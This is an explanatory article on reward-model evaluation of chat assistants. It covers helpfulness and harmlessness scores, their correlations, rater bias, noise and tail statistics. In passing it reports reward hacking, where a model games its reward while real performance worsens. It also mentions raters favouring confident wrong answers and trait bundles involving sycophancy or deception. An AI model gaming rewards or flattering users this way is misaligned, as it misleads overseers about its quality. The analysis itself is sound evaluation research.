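# When One Model Ranks Highly on Both Helpfulness and Harmlessness: Telling Genuine Quality from Shared Rater Bias

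## What the two scores measure and what a double top rank can mean

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for a better response. Developers of chat assistants use these numbers to train their models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to rank whole language models against each other. An assistant should do what people ask and also avoid causing harm, so developers often train one reward model to judge helpfulness and another to judge harmlessness, which gives them two rankings of the same language models. The two rankings usually agree only weakly. A language model near the top of both may be good in both respects, but luck, training aimed at the two reward models, or an error the reward models share could produce the same scores.

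A *rater* is whatever gives the score: a reward model, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, or a person.

### How a reward model gets its numbers

Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers infer one from people's choices. An annotator gets a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Meta collected more than a million such choices for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). The developers then take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the model until its numbers match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

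What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

where r is the score. Suppose y scores 2.0 and z scores 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator picks y. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3 about 95%. During training, each comparison carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator really made. If the annotator picked y, the penalty is 0.31; if the annotator picked z, it is 1.31. Training lowers the average penalty over all the comparisons, which makes the procedure, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points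 out, a logistic regression on score differences.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73% as 2.0 and 1.0. A raw score of 2.0 therefore means nothing without the score of another response to the same prompt. The gaps do predict annotators' choices, at least on familiar material. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the formula's predictions with those choices and found a close match for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

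### Why there are two raters

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. The complete answer is more helpful, but the refusal is more harmless. An annotator who has to say which is simply "better" must decide how to weigh the two attributes, and the next annotator may weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rank each pair independently for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a separate model on each set of rankings. The attributes can conflict so strongly that Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

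The sign of the second score needs checking before anyone compares rankings. Dai and colleagues call their harmlessness rater a cost model, and a higher cost means a more harmful response; *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) follows the same convention. A harmlessness score in the sense needed here is the cost with its sign reversed, so that higher is better on both scales. (The cost model is also a partial exception to the rule that raw scores have no fixed level: an extra training term, based on labels of "safe" and "unsafe", puts its zero at the border between the two.)

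Reward models that rate helpfulness and safety separately can still have a lot in common. Meta started both of its raters from chat-model checkpoints, included some safety data in the helpfulness rater's training, and drew about a tenth of the safety rater's data from helpfulness comparisons. On Meta's safety test set, the helpfulness rater matched the annotators' choices 62.8% of the time, nearly as often as the safety rater, at 64.5%. The gap was larger on the helpfulness test set, where the safety rater matched 56.2% of choices and the helpfulness rater 63.2%. Some of the overlap between the raters is presumably a sound standard for good answers, but some could be shared error.

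### From scored responses to a ranking of models

A reward model scores individual responses, so ranking language models requires combining those scores. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's score on a prompt as the average reward its responses would receive over repeated sampling, and estimates it as the mean reward of 32 sampled responses. Averaging these estimates over many prompts gives one number for each language model.

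Hasanaliyev and colleagues explain that training only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to the scores of all responses to a given prompt, such as +5 on a cooking question and −3 on a tax question. If every language model answers the same prompts, these constants shift every average by the same amount and cancel when the averages are compared. If the language models answer different prompts, the constants don't cancel, and the ranking partly reflects which prompts each model answered.

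With all the language models tested on a common set of prompts, the last step is to subtract the models' mean result from each model's result and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the *helpfulness score* and the *harmlessness score*. Both are relative to the models compared, so a model may score high among weak models without being especially helpful or harmless.

Suppose someone scores 100 language models in this way and the two scores correlate at 0.3. That is weak on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, so each score accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other. Model M scores +2.5 on both. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 models should score about +2.5, so M is at or near the top of both lists.

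### Four explanations

M may have genuine quality on both attributes, meaning that careful people who applied the standards meant for the raters would judge its responses unusually helpful and unusually harmless.

M may rank highly by luck, because the evaluation used only a sample of possible prompts and responses, and that sample may have favoured M. If both raters score the same responses, one lucky sample can raise both scores. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analyses one public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant, so those gaps could be due to chance.

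Or M's developers may have optimised it against these raters or closely related ones, either by using their scores as the training signal or by keeping whichever version of M scored best. Some of the resulting gain can be real improvement. The rest is what *Llama 2* calls reward hacking, where a model exploits weaknesses in the reward and its score rises while its actual performance gets worse.

Finally, the two raters may share a bias that favours M. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity, stylistic preferences and training artifacts among the hidden factors that bias several language-model judges in the same direction. For example, the reward models of Bai and colleagues strongly favoured a fluent, confident and subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work over an honest "I don't know". If a helpfulness rater and a harmlessness rater both overrate polish,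 a language model with polished answers will rank higher on both lists without being more helpful or more harmless.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. M could be a good model that also scored above its usual level by chance and writes in a style both raters overvalue. I expect that most double top ranks in practice have some mixture of these causes.

### The score equation

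A little notation keeps the possibilities apart. Write S₁ for a language model's helpfulness score and S₂ for its harmlessness score. Then

S₁ = Q₁ + B + E₁ + N₁

S₂ = Q₂ + B + E₂ + N₂

Q is genuine quality on the attribute being scored. B is shared bias, which moves both scores in the same direction. E is the rater's own error, which the other rater does not share, and N is noise from which prompts and responses were sampled. Every term is measured in standard deviations from the mean of the models compared, so being equally generous to all of them adds nothing to a rater's B or E.

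*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits rater error into a common part and a private part for panels of judges, and the same split is used here. Using the same B in both lines is a simplification, since one rater may over-reward polish more than the other. Optimisation has no letter of its own because it can increase several terms at once. It increases Q if the training really improves the responses, and B and E if the training reinforces the raters' mistakes.

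An evaluator sees only M's total scores, which are 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.5 for harmlessness. The helpfulness score might be made up of 1.2 of quality, 0.7 of shared bias, 0.3 of the rater's own error and 0.3 of noise. The harmlessness score might be made up of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, in the same order.

Q₁ and Q₂ are different things, and this is where the problem departs from the usual one of several judges scoring a single quality. They may nevertheless be correlated. A more competent language model may both answer ordinary questions better and recognise a dangerous request more reliably. Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of their training improved the same 7-billion-parameter model on both attributes according to human evaluators, so the two can at least rise together. If the errors and the noise are independent of each other and of quality, the equations give

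correlation of S₁ and S₂ = covariance of Q₁ and Q₂ + variance of B

The correlation of 0.3 among the hundred models could therefore come entirely from general competence, or entirely from shared rater bias if helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, so a positive correlation alone is not evidence of bias.

### Why more prompts do not remove bias

The obvious remedy for an unreliable score is to collect more data, and for N it works. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. The typical error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. (Prompts that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, count for less than their number suggests, and the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive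 one.)

B and E remain however many prompts are averaged, because they depend on habits that M brings to every prompt. If M writes polished answers and both raters overrate polish, they do so on every prompt, and averaging doesn't remove the bias. With unlimited prompts, M's scores in the split above would settle at 2.2 and 2.1, and both would still include the 0.7 of shared bias.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversational test, and then each judge all the answers. For GPT-5.2, question difficulty, random sampling and leftover noise contributed about 1.27 to the variance of a single score. Averaging over 80 questions cuts that to about 0.016. The choice of judge contributed 0.34, which adding questions does not reduce. Part of this is leniency, which raises every model's score without changing the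 ranking. But the choice of judge also affected the ranking, with three different models taking first place across the five judges.

Zhu and colleagues rotate judges across the questions to deal with the differences between them. This helps with E but does nothing for B, because a bias shared by the whole panel goes into the panel's average and looks exactly like quality. Using more computation per judgment has a similar limit. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that it steadily reduced the variance of a language-model judge's rankings but left a residual bias.

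Assessing a case like M's therefore starts with measuring how the two scores are related and working out how often one model should rank top on both, given that relation. The next step is to allow for chance and optimisation. Tests for shared bias, and then evidence from outside the two raters, can help explain whatever remains.

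## Measuring how the two scores are related

The correlation of 0.3 among the hundred models in the example is a *between-model correlation*, calculated from one pair of average scores per model. The same scores can yield other correlations, which may be much larger or smaller, or have the opposite sign. Published work often reports one of those instead, so a reported correlation of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing which cases went into the calculation.

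### One set of scores, several correlations

Suppose every language model answers every prompt and both raters score every response, with the sign of any cost score reversed. The usual (Pearson) correlation of two columns of numbers is

r = covariance / (standard deviation of column 1 × standard deviation of column 2)

where the covariance is the average product of the two deviations from their means. The evaluator still has to decide what makes up a row, and which mean the deviations start from.

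| Correlation | One row per | Deviations from | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | response | the overall mean | responses with high helpfulness scores, whatever the prompt, tend to have high harmlessness scores |
| Within-prompt | response | the mean for that prompt | of several answers to one prompt, those scored as more helpful also tend to be scored as more harmless |
| Between-model | language model | the mean of all models | models with high average helpfulness scores tend to have high average harmlessness scores |

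The pooled correlation is the easiest to compute, but it is the hardest to interpret for reward models because a reward model can add a constant to all its scores on a prompt. If both raters' constants are high on the same prompts, the pooled correlation can be positive even if the raters disagree about the answers to every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean from each rater's scores removes the constants.

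The within-prompt and between-model correlations can have opposite signs. Take the variance that remains in each score once the prompt means are gone. Suppose a tenth of it comes from stable differences between language models and nine tenths from whatever is particular to one response. Suppose also that the stable parts of the two scores correlate at 0.33, because more competent models do better at both, while the response-specific parts correlate at −0.3, because a fuller answer to a risky question is more useful and more dangerous. For single responses to the same prompt, the correlation is

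0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.24

Averaging each model's scores over 200 prompts leaves the stable parts unchanged but divides the response-specific variance and covariance by 200, so the correlation of the averages is (0.033 − 0.00135) / (0.1 + 0.0045), or 0.30. An evaluator could therefore correctly find both that the two attributes conflict within prompts and that they have the mild positive relation of the running example between models.

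Someone who samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the best one needs the within-prompt correlation between the two scores, preferably measured on responses from a single language model. The between-model correlation determines whether it is surprising that Model M ranks first on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### How far apart the levels can be

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from a simpler problem, in which a judge and a reference label both concern the same quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious candidate responses. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model under different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response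 from 0 to 100, and Landesberg used the quality label in the data, between 0 and 1 for each response, as the reference.

Across all the responses, the judge's scores and the labels correlated at 0.47. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. The difference arises because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every candidate, and both the scores and the labels were low for those prompts. The remaining 26% and 19% of the variance lay within prompts, so differences between responses to the same prompt account for 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the overall 0.47, and agreement about prompts accounts for the other 0.41.

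Agreement about prompts doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg had the judge pick the best of the four candidates, and its picks captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, against about 25% for guessing.

Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale and gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell to 3.9% of pairs on a matched set, and the share of the possible gain it captured when choosing between two responses rose from 21% to 61%. However, that set included some deliberately bad responses, which make the task easier, and direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four candidates. Reward models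 produce finer-grained numbers and seldom tie, but an evaluator using prompted language models as raters should count the ties before interpreting a low within-prompt correlation as real disagreement.

The overall correlation also depends heavily on which responses are included. Landesberg's data had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious responses apart. The overall correlation was also higher than the within-prompt correlation for judges other than GPT-5. In a follow-up test on 500 shared prompts, this was true of all five judges, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 overall, 0.70 within prompts) to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 overall, 0.23 within prompts).

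The within-prompt figure is not always the right one to use. Landesberg limits the warning to choices among responses to one prompt, and says that aggregate measures can be the right ones for ranking whole models, where the main danger is a bias in the judge that distorts the ranking, as in M's case. The 0.47 also can't be used as a between-model correlation, because the serious responses came from only three model set-ups and most of the variation was between prompts.

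### What researchers have measured for helpfulness and harmlessness

The best-known evidence on the two attributes dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns responses more than models. In the preference data of Bai and colleagues, people judged each response for either helpfulness or harmlessness, never both, so the two human judgments can't be correlated across responses. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with ordinary text tasks and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response.

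Bai and colleagues' raters did much worse than chance on the attribute they weren't trained for, which suggests a negative relation between the two scores within a prompt. When someone was trying to provoke harm, the response that the helpfulness rater preferred was usually the one that crowdworkers considered more harmful.

Meta's helpfulness rater matched annotators' safety choices 62.8% of the time, which is a positive relation. The two companies used different prompts, annotator instructions and training data, and Meta had put some safety data into its helpfulness rater. The sign of the within-prompt relation seems to depend on those choices at least as much as on the two attributes themselves. It may also depend on the rater's size. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained raters on both kinds of data, larger raters did better on both attributes and were less sensitive to the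 proportions of the mixture.

Correlating human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness directly requires people to judge the same responses on both. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected such data in *BeaverTails*. The Alpaca-7B model wrote several answers to each of a set of provocative questions, and crowdworkers labeled every answer as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has about 362,000 pairs of answers with both kinds of preference.

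Ji and colleagues also trained a helpfulness rater on part of this data and report that its scores were "not significantly correlated" with the safe and unsafe labels. They plot the score distributions but give no coefficient. The result is consistent with a weak relation, but we can infer little about Model M from it because a yes-or-no label discards most of the information about how harmful an answer is, the comparison pools answers to different questions, and every answer came from the same language model.

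In the same research programme, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 61.65% when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the questions were separate. The crowdworkers also agreed more often with the researchers who checked their work. This is a good reason to treat the two attributes separately, but it doesn't show how strongly they are related. Dai and colleagues plot helpfulness scores against cost scores for thousands of responses, but again do not report a correlation coefficient.

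The reward model ArmoRM gives each response 19 separate scores, but these may not offer a more direct answer. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports training only the last linear layer to produce them. Each score is therefore a different weighted sum of the same underlying features, so some correlation among them would be unsurprising.

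One informal analysis, posted online without peer review, computed rank correlations between all pairs of the 19 scores over 1,600 responses from Anthropic's preference data. The average absolute correlation was 0.454, and the correlation between helpfulness and safety was 0.706. The helpfulness-safety correlation is much stronger than the weak relation in the running example, but there are two problems with using it.

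One problem is that the informal analysis must have misnamed at least some of the scores. The model's documentation, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists two helpfulness scores from different data sets and a single safety score, which comes from the BeaverTails labels. It lists no score for harmlessness, engagement, relevance or depth, although all four names appear in the analysis. It is therefore unclear which two scores correlated at 0.706. The average of 0.454 is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the names.

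The other problem, which affects both figures, is that the analysis pooled all 1,600 responses, two to each of 800 prompts. Much of the correlation could be agreement about prompts, as in Landesberg's data. The figures are at most a hint that scores with different names can be correlated when they come from the same features.

### Evidence across models

Dai and colleagues come closest to the between-model comparison needed for Model M. They computed Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, for Alpaca-7B and the three versions produced by successive rounds of their safety training. When humans judged the comparisons, the final version scored 364 points higher than the original on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged them, the gains were 245 and 268.

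The two attributes clearly rise together across these four models, even though Dai and colleagues say they often conflict in individual responses. But all four are versions of one model, and the training aimed to improve both attributes. A hundred models from different developers, some cautious and some permissive, could show a weaker relationship or a negative one.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 raters, some of them reward models and some prompted language models, on pairs of responses. It reports how often each rater picked the better response, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation between the two accuracies, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.70, so raters that are good at judging helpfulness tend to be good at judging harmlessness. This is easy to mistake for a between-model correlation, but it doesn't show whether the language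 models being scored do well on both.

The same figures illustrate how much a correlation can depend on a few weak cases. Without the two raters that came last overall, it drops from 0.70 to about 0.50. A ranking that includes some old or poorly trained language models could get a higher between-model correlation in the same way. (Keeping only the best models changes the correlation too, which matters for the next section.)

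None of these works reports how helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate across a broad set of language models. An evaluator would do best to estimate this correlation from the models being ranked, rather than use a value from a study of responses.

### How many models the estimate needs

A between-model correlation has one data point per model, so it can be imprecise even after an evaluation of thousands of prompts. The standard way to get an interval is to transform r into

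z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The evaluator goes 1.96 standard errors either way and transforms the ends back.

With r = 0.3 and 30 models, z is 0.310 and its standard error is 0.192. The 95% interval runs from −0.068 to 0.687 for z, which is −0.07 to 0.60 for r. An evaluator with 30 models therefore can't rule out that the scores are unrelated or that they are fairly strongly related. With the hundred models of the running example, the interval for r narrows to between 0.11 and 0.47. With four models, as in the comparison by Dai and colleagues, even an observed correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1.

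These intervals assume that scores are roughly bell-shaped and that models are independent. The second assumption usually doesn't fully hold. If the hundred models include ten variants of one base model, those ten provide less information than ten unrelated models would, so the intervals are too narrow. One rough check is to keep a single model from each family and see whether the correlation changes much.

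### Noise in the averages

Noise from the choice of prompts and responses also affects the size of the correlation. If the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other, it pulls the correlation towards zero, because part of what the evaluator correlates is random. The correction uses *reliability*, the share of a score's variance that would recur with fresh prompts and responses:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of S₁ × reliability of S₂)

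Suppose the helpfulness scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the harmlessness scores 0.6, perhaps because the evaluator had fewer dangerous prompts than ordinary ones. An observed correlation of 0.3 then implies a correlation of 0.3 / √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.43, between the scores the models would have with unlimited prompts.

To estimate reliability, the evaluator can split the prompts at random into two halves, average each model's scores within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across models. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full average is 2h/(1 + h), because the full average uses twice as many prompts as either half. For example, a correlation of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.8.

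The corrected correlation of 0.43 is larger than the original 0.3 but no more certain. If the 0.3 came from 30 models, its interval of −0.07 to 0.60 becomes −0.10 to 0.86 after the same division, without allowing for error in the reliabilities. The correction removes only N, the sampling noise in the score equation. It leaves shared bias in place, because that bias recurs on fresh prompts and so counts as reliable variance. The 0.43 is therefore the correlation between two sets of stable scores, including any bias in them. The correlation between genuine helpfulness and genuine harmlessness could be higher or lower.

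### When both raters score the same responses

The correction also relies on the two scores having independent noise, and a common way of running the evaluation breaks that assumption. It is cheap to generate one set of responses and give it to both raters. But if M happens to produce unusually clear answers in that set, both of its scores may go up together. The correlation of the two scores then has an extra term:

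correlation of S₁ and S₂ = covariance of Q₁ and Q₂ + variance of B + covariance of N₁ and N₂

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, noise makes up 0.2 of the variance in one score and 0.4 in the other. If the two noise terms correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.4), or 0.14, which is nearly half of the observed correlation of 0.3. The stable part accounts for the remaining 0.16, and dividing that by √(0.8 × 0.6) gives a corrected correlation of 0.23. The standard correction gives 0.43.

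Using the same responses for both scores can make the observed correlation too high or too low, depending on how the two scores vary together across repeated responses from the same model. If M's sampled answers happen to be fuller than usual, and this raises its helpfulness score but lowers its harmlessness score, the noise terms correlate negatively and the observed correlation is too low.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by taking the helpfulness averages from a random half of the prompts and the harmlessness averages from the other half, so that no response contributes to both scores. Each average then rests on half as many prompts, so the reliabilities in this example fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to about 0.67 and 0.43, and the correlation should fall as well. Its expected value is about 0.23 if the noise was independent and about 0.12 if the noise correlated at 0.5. Repeating the split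 many times and averaging the results makes the comparison depend less on any one split.

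## What to expect at the top of two weakly correlated rankings

Among 100 models whose two scores correlate at 0.3, the model with the highest helpfulness score typically ranks around 23rd for harmlessness. On average, it scores about +2.5 for helpfulness and +0.75 for harmlessness. It leads both lists only about 5% of the time, so Model M's position is unusual. It would be more unusual if the scores were unrelated, because the top model for helpfulness would then lead both lists only 1% of the time.

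### Why one list's leader seldom leads the other

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives a geometric explanation. If each model is plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, positively correlated scores form a rough ellipse that tilts up to the right. Because the ellipse is rounded, its rightmost point isn't its highest. For normally distributed scores measured in standard deviations from the mean, the harmlessness score at the rightmost point is r times the helpfulness score, where r is the correlation. With r = 0.3, a model at that point with a helpfulness score of 2.5 has a harmlessness score of 0.75.

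Lewis also explains the effect by counting. Suppose wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were unrelated. A population with ten people above +4 standard deviations in intelligence would have more than 400 above +3. Only about 2% of either group would be above +2 in conscientiousness, so we'd expect none among the ten but nine or ten among the 400. Someone at +3 and +2 would be richer than someone at +4 and 0. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group and isn't the most intelligent.

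The helpfulness leader probably has good general competence, which raises both its scores, and a large advantage that raises only its helpfulness score. That advantage could come from real skill at ordinary tasks, an error by the helpfulness rater or a lucky sample of prompts.

The two rankings would have different leaders even without a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the wealth example, being more intelligent doesn't make anyone less conscientious. There may also be a trade-off, for instance if the most helpful model is too willing to answer dangerous questions, and Lewis expects hidden trade-offs of this kind to be common.

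### The figures for a hundred models

The calculation assumes that the scores are bivariate normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. The harmlessness score of a model with helpfulness score s then follows a bell curve with

mean = r × s

standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.3, harmlessness scores among models with the same helpfulness score have a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 1.0 across all models. Knowing a model's helpfulness score therefore doesn't narrow down its harmlessness score much.

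The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay on extreme values. With a correlation of 0.3, the model that ranks first on helpfulness therefore averages 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75, standard deviations above the mean on harmlessness, and a little under a quarter of the models score higher than that. The helpfulness leader is in the top tenth for harmlessness about 29% of the time and below the mean about 22% of the time.

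The chance that one model leads both lists is

P = n ∬ f(x, y) × F(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹ dx dy

where n is the number of models and f is the joint density of the two scores. F(x, y) is the chance that another model scores below x on helpfulness and below y on harmlessness. All n − 1 other models must do so, which explains the power, and any of the n models could be the double leader, which explains the factor n in front. For n = 100 and r = 0.3, the result is about 5%.

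*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates the same probability by simulation for a correlation of 0.25. The same case leads on both measures 58.0% of the time when there are two cases and 11.1% of the time when there are 20. With 100 cases, the correlation has to reach about 0.91 for the same case to lead on both measures half the time.

The essay also describes the probability of a double lead as approaching 1/n, the value for unrelated scores, as the number of cases grows. This is easy to misread, because although both probabilities shrink to zero, the ratio between them rises. With a correlation of 0.25, a double lead is 1.2 times as likely as it would be by coincidence for two cases, 2.2 times as likely for 20, and about five times as likely for the hundred models of the running example. Double leaders are therefore rarer in longer lists, but coincidence is a less plausible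 explanation when one does appear.

### How the overlap thins towards the top

Ranking near the top of both lists is easier than leading both. Let p be the size of the top group, such as 0.1 for the top tenth, and t the score that a share p of the models exceed. Given a place in the top group on one score, the chance of a place in the top group on the other is

overlap = (1/p) ∫ φ(x) × [1 − Φ((t − r x) / √(1 − r²))] dx, for x from t upwards

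φ is the height of the bell curve, and Φ is the share of the area under it to the left of a given value. The term in square brackets is the chance that a model with first score x also clears the second cutoff. The integral averages that chance over all models that cleared the first cutoff.

| Correlation | Top tenth | Top hundredth | Top thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
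| 0.6 | 39% | 19% | 9.5% |

The overlap depends only on the models' ranks. A copula is the joint distribution of two scores after each is converted to a percentile. Meyer (2009) surveys the copula of the bivariate normal distribution and gives simple bounds for its diagonal, which is the chance that both percentiles fall below the same value. At the 90th percentile with r = 0.3, that chance is 82.2%, so the other 17.8% of models are above the 90th percentile on at least one score. Since 10% are above it on each score, 2.2% are above it on both, which is 22% of the top 10% on either score, as shown in the table.

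In the row for 0.3, the overlap falls from 22% to 1.5%, but it rises from about twice to about 15 times what unrelated scores would produce. The correlation therefore "disappears" at the top only in the sense that the absolute overlap shrinks. For M, the absolute rate is how often to expect a case like it, while the multiple measures how strongly the scores are tied together.

### When the tails stay together

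*Tail dependence* is the value that the overlap approaches as the top group shrinks:

λ = limit, as p approaches 0, of P(S₂ is in its top p, given that S₁ is in its top p)

If λ is zero, the share of the top cases on one score that are also top cases on the other falls toward zero as the top group gets smaller. If λ is 0.4, that share approaches 40%.

For bivariate normal scores with any correlation below 1, λ is zero. Take a model whose helpfulness score is exactly at the cutoff t. Its harmlessness score averages r × t, so on average it misses the same cutoff by (1 − r) × t. Dividing by the standard deviation √(1 − r²) gives a shortfall of

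t × √((1 − r) / (1 + r))

standard deviations, which for r = 0.3 is 0.73t. At the cutoff for the top tenth, the shortfall is 0.94 standard deviations. It is 1.7 for the top hundredth and 2.3 for the top thousandth. Since it grows without limit as the cutoff rises, the chance of making it up falls to zero. A stronger correlation slows the growth but can't stop it. Scatter plots can give the opposite impression. Liu (2025), in *Why Gaussian Copulas Look Dense at Corners but Have Zero Tail Dependence*, points out that the density can be high in the corner where both scores are large even though the overlap vanishes in the limit.

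However, real scores need not follow a bell curve. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* (2026), an informal reply to Lewis's argument, starts with people who reached the top of several fields, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger in bodybuilding, film and politics. If about 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people were elite and success in different fields were unrelated, about one person would be elite in two fields, but the post counts about 50.

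That comparison is weaker evidence for tail dependence than it seems. For a group as select as one person in 80,000, a plain normal correlation of 0.3 makes double membership roughly a hundred times as likely as it would be by chance, so it could account for the 50 without any tail dependence. The gaps are larger for people who were elite in three or four fields, and a correlation of 0.3 wouldn't explain those as easily. But the post's author picked the fields already knowing who had succeeded in them, and acknowledges this in a footnote.

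The reply is more useful on how extreme values of two measures could occur together. One way is a common cause that occasionally takes very large values. Another is a cascade, in which success in one field leads to success in the next, as when fame from bodybuilding led Schwarzenegger to film roles and later helped him become governor. Similarly, a developer whose helpful model sells well could afford more safety work. The post also notes that heavy tails, meaning extreme values much more common than under a bell curve, aren't enough to produce this pattern. Two unrelated heavy-tailed scores have zero tail dependence, so the extreme values have to come from something the scores share.

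A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each score is the sum of a common part and a private part, and the common part supplies 30% of the variance, which makes the correlation 0.3. If every part follows a bell curve, λ is zero. Now suppose instead that for every part the chance of exceeding a very high value u falls in proportion to 1/u³. A score then becomes extreme almost always because one of its parts is extreme, and λ is the share of those cases that are due to the common part:

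λ = 0.3^1.5 / (0.3^1.5 + 0.7^1.5) = 0.22

(Raising a variance to the power 1.5 gives the cube of the standard deviation.) The overlap would level off near 22% instead of falling to zero, even though the correlation is still 0.3. If only the common part were heavy-tailed and the private parts followed a bell curve, λ would be 1, and the same models would be at the very top of both lists.

The part common to both scores could be quality or bias. A rare advance in training might put a few models far ahead on both attributes, but a style that both raters greatly overrate would have the same effect on the scores. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* collects some evidence that the traits of language models come in bundles. For example, researchers who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious advice on unrelated prompts. The post distinguishes a good bundle,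 in which helpfulness rises with honesty, from a bad one, in which it rises with sycophancy or deception. Its author doesn't claim to know which is more common, or whether either persists at the extremes.

The running example's hundred models are also too few to distinguish zero tail dependence from a moderate amount. Each top tenth contains ten models, and the normal calculation predicts that about two will be in both, but anything from none to four would be unremarkable. M's +2.5 shows no sign of heavy tails, because the best of 100 draws from a bell curve would average that much, with the runner-up at about +2.1. A leader at +5 on both scores, far ahead of every other model, would be a better reason to suspect a heavy-tailed common factor.

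### The trade-off that selection creates

An evaluator often sees only the better models, because developers don't release the worst ones and leaderboards drop them. This selection changes the correlation between the two rankings and can reverse it.

Suppose the evaluator keeps the top tenth of models by the sum of the two scores. Call the sum T and the difference between the scores D. The correlation between two scores with equal variances is

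r = (variance of T − variance of D) / (variance of T + variance of D)

Among all the models, T has a variance of 2(1 + r), or 2.6, and D has a variance of 2(1 − r), or 1.4, which gives back the correlation of 0.3. Keeping only the highest sums makes the remaining sums much more alike, and the variance of T drops to 0.44. For normal scores the difference is independent of the sum, so the variance of D stays at 1.4. The correlation among the models kept is

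(0.44 − 1.4) / (0.44 + 1.4) = −0.52

The kept models have similar totals, so one with a higher helpfulness score tends to have a lower harmlessness score. Selection alone produces this pattern, without any developer having to sacrifice one attribute for the other.

Even mild selection by total score can hide the original correlation. Dropping only the lowest quarter of models brings it to about zero, keeping the top half brings it to −0.19, and keeping the top 1% of a very large population would bring it to −0.70. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why the tails come apart* identifies this as Berkson's paradox and gives school admissions as an example. Math and verbal test scores are positively correlated across all pupils, but they can be negatively correlated within a school that admits pupils with similar totals.

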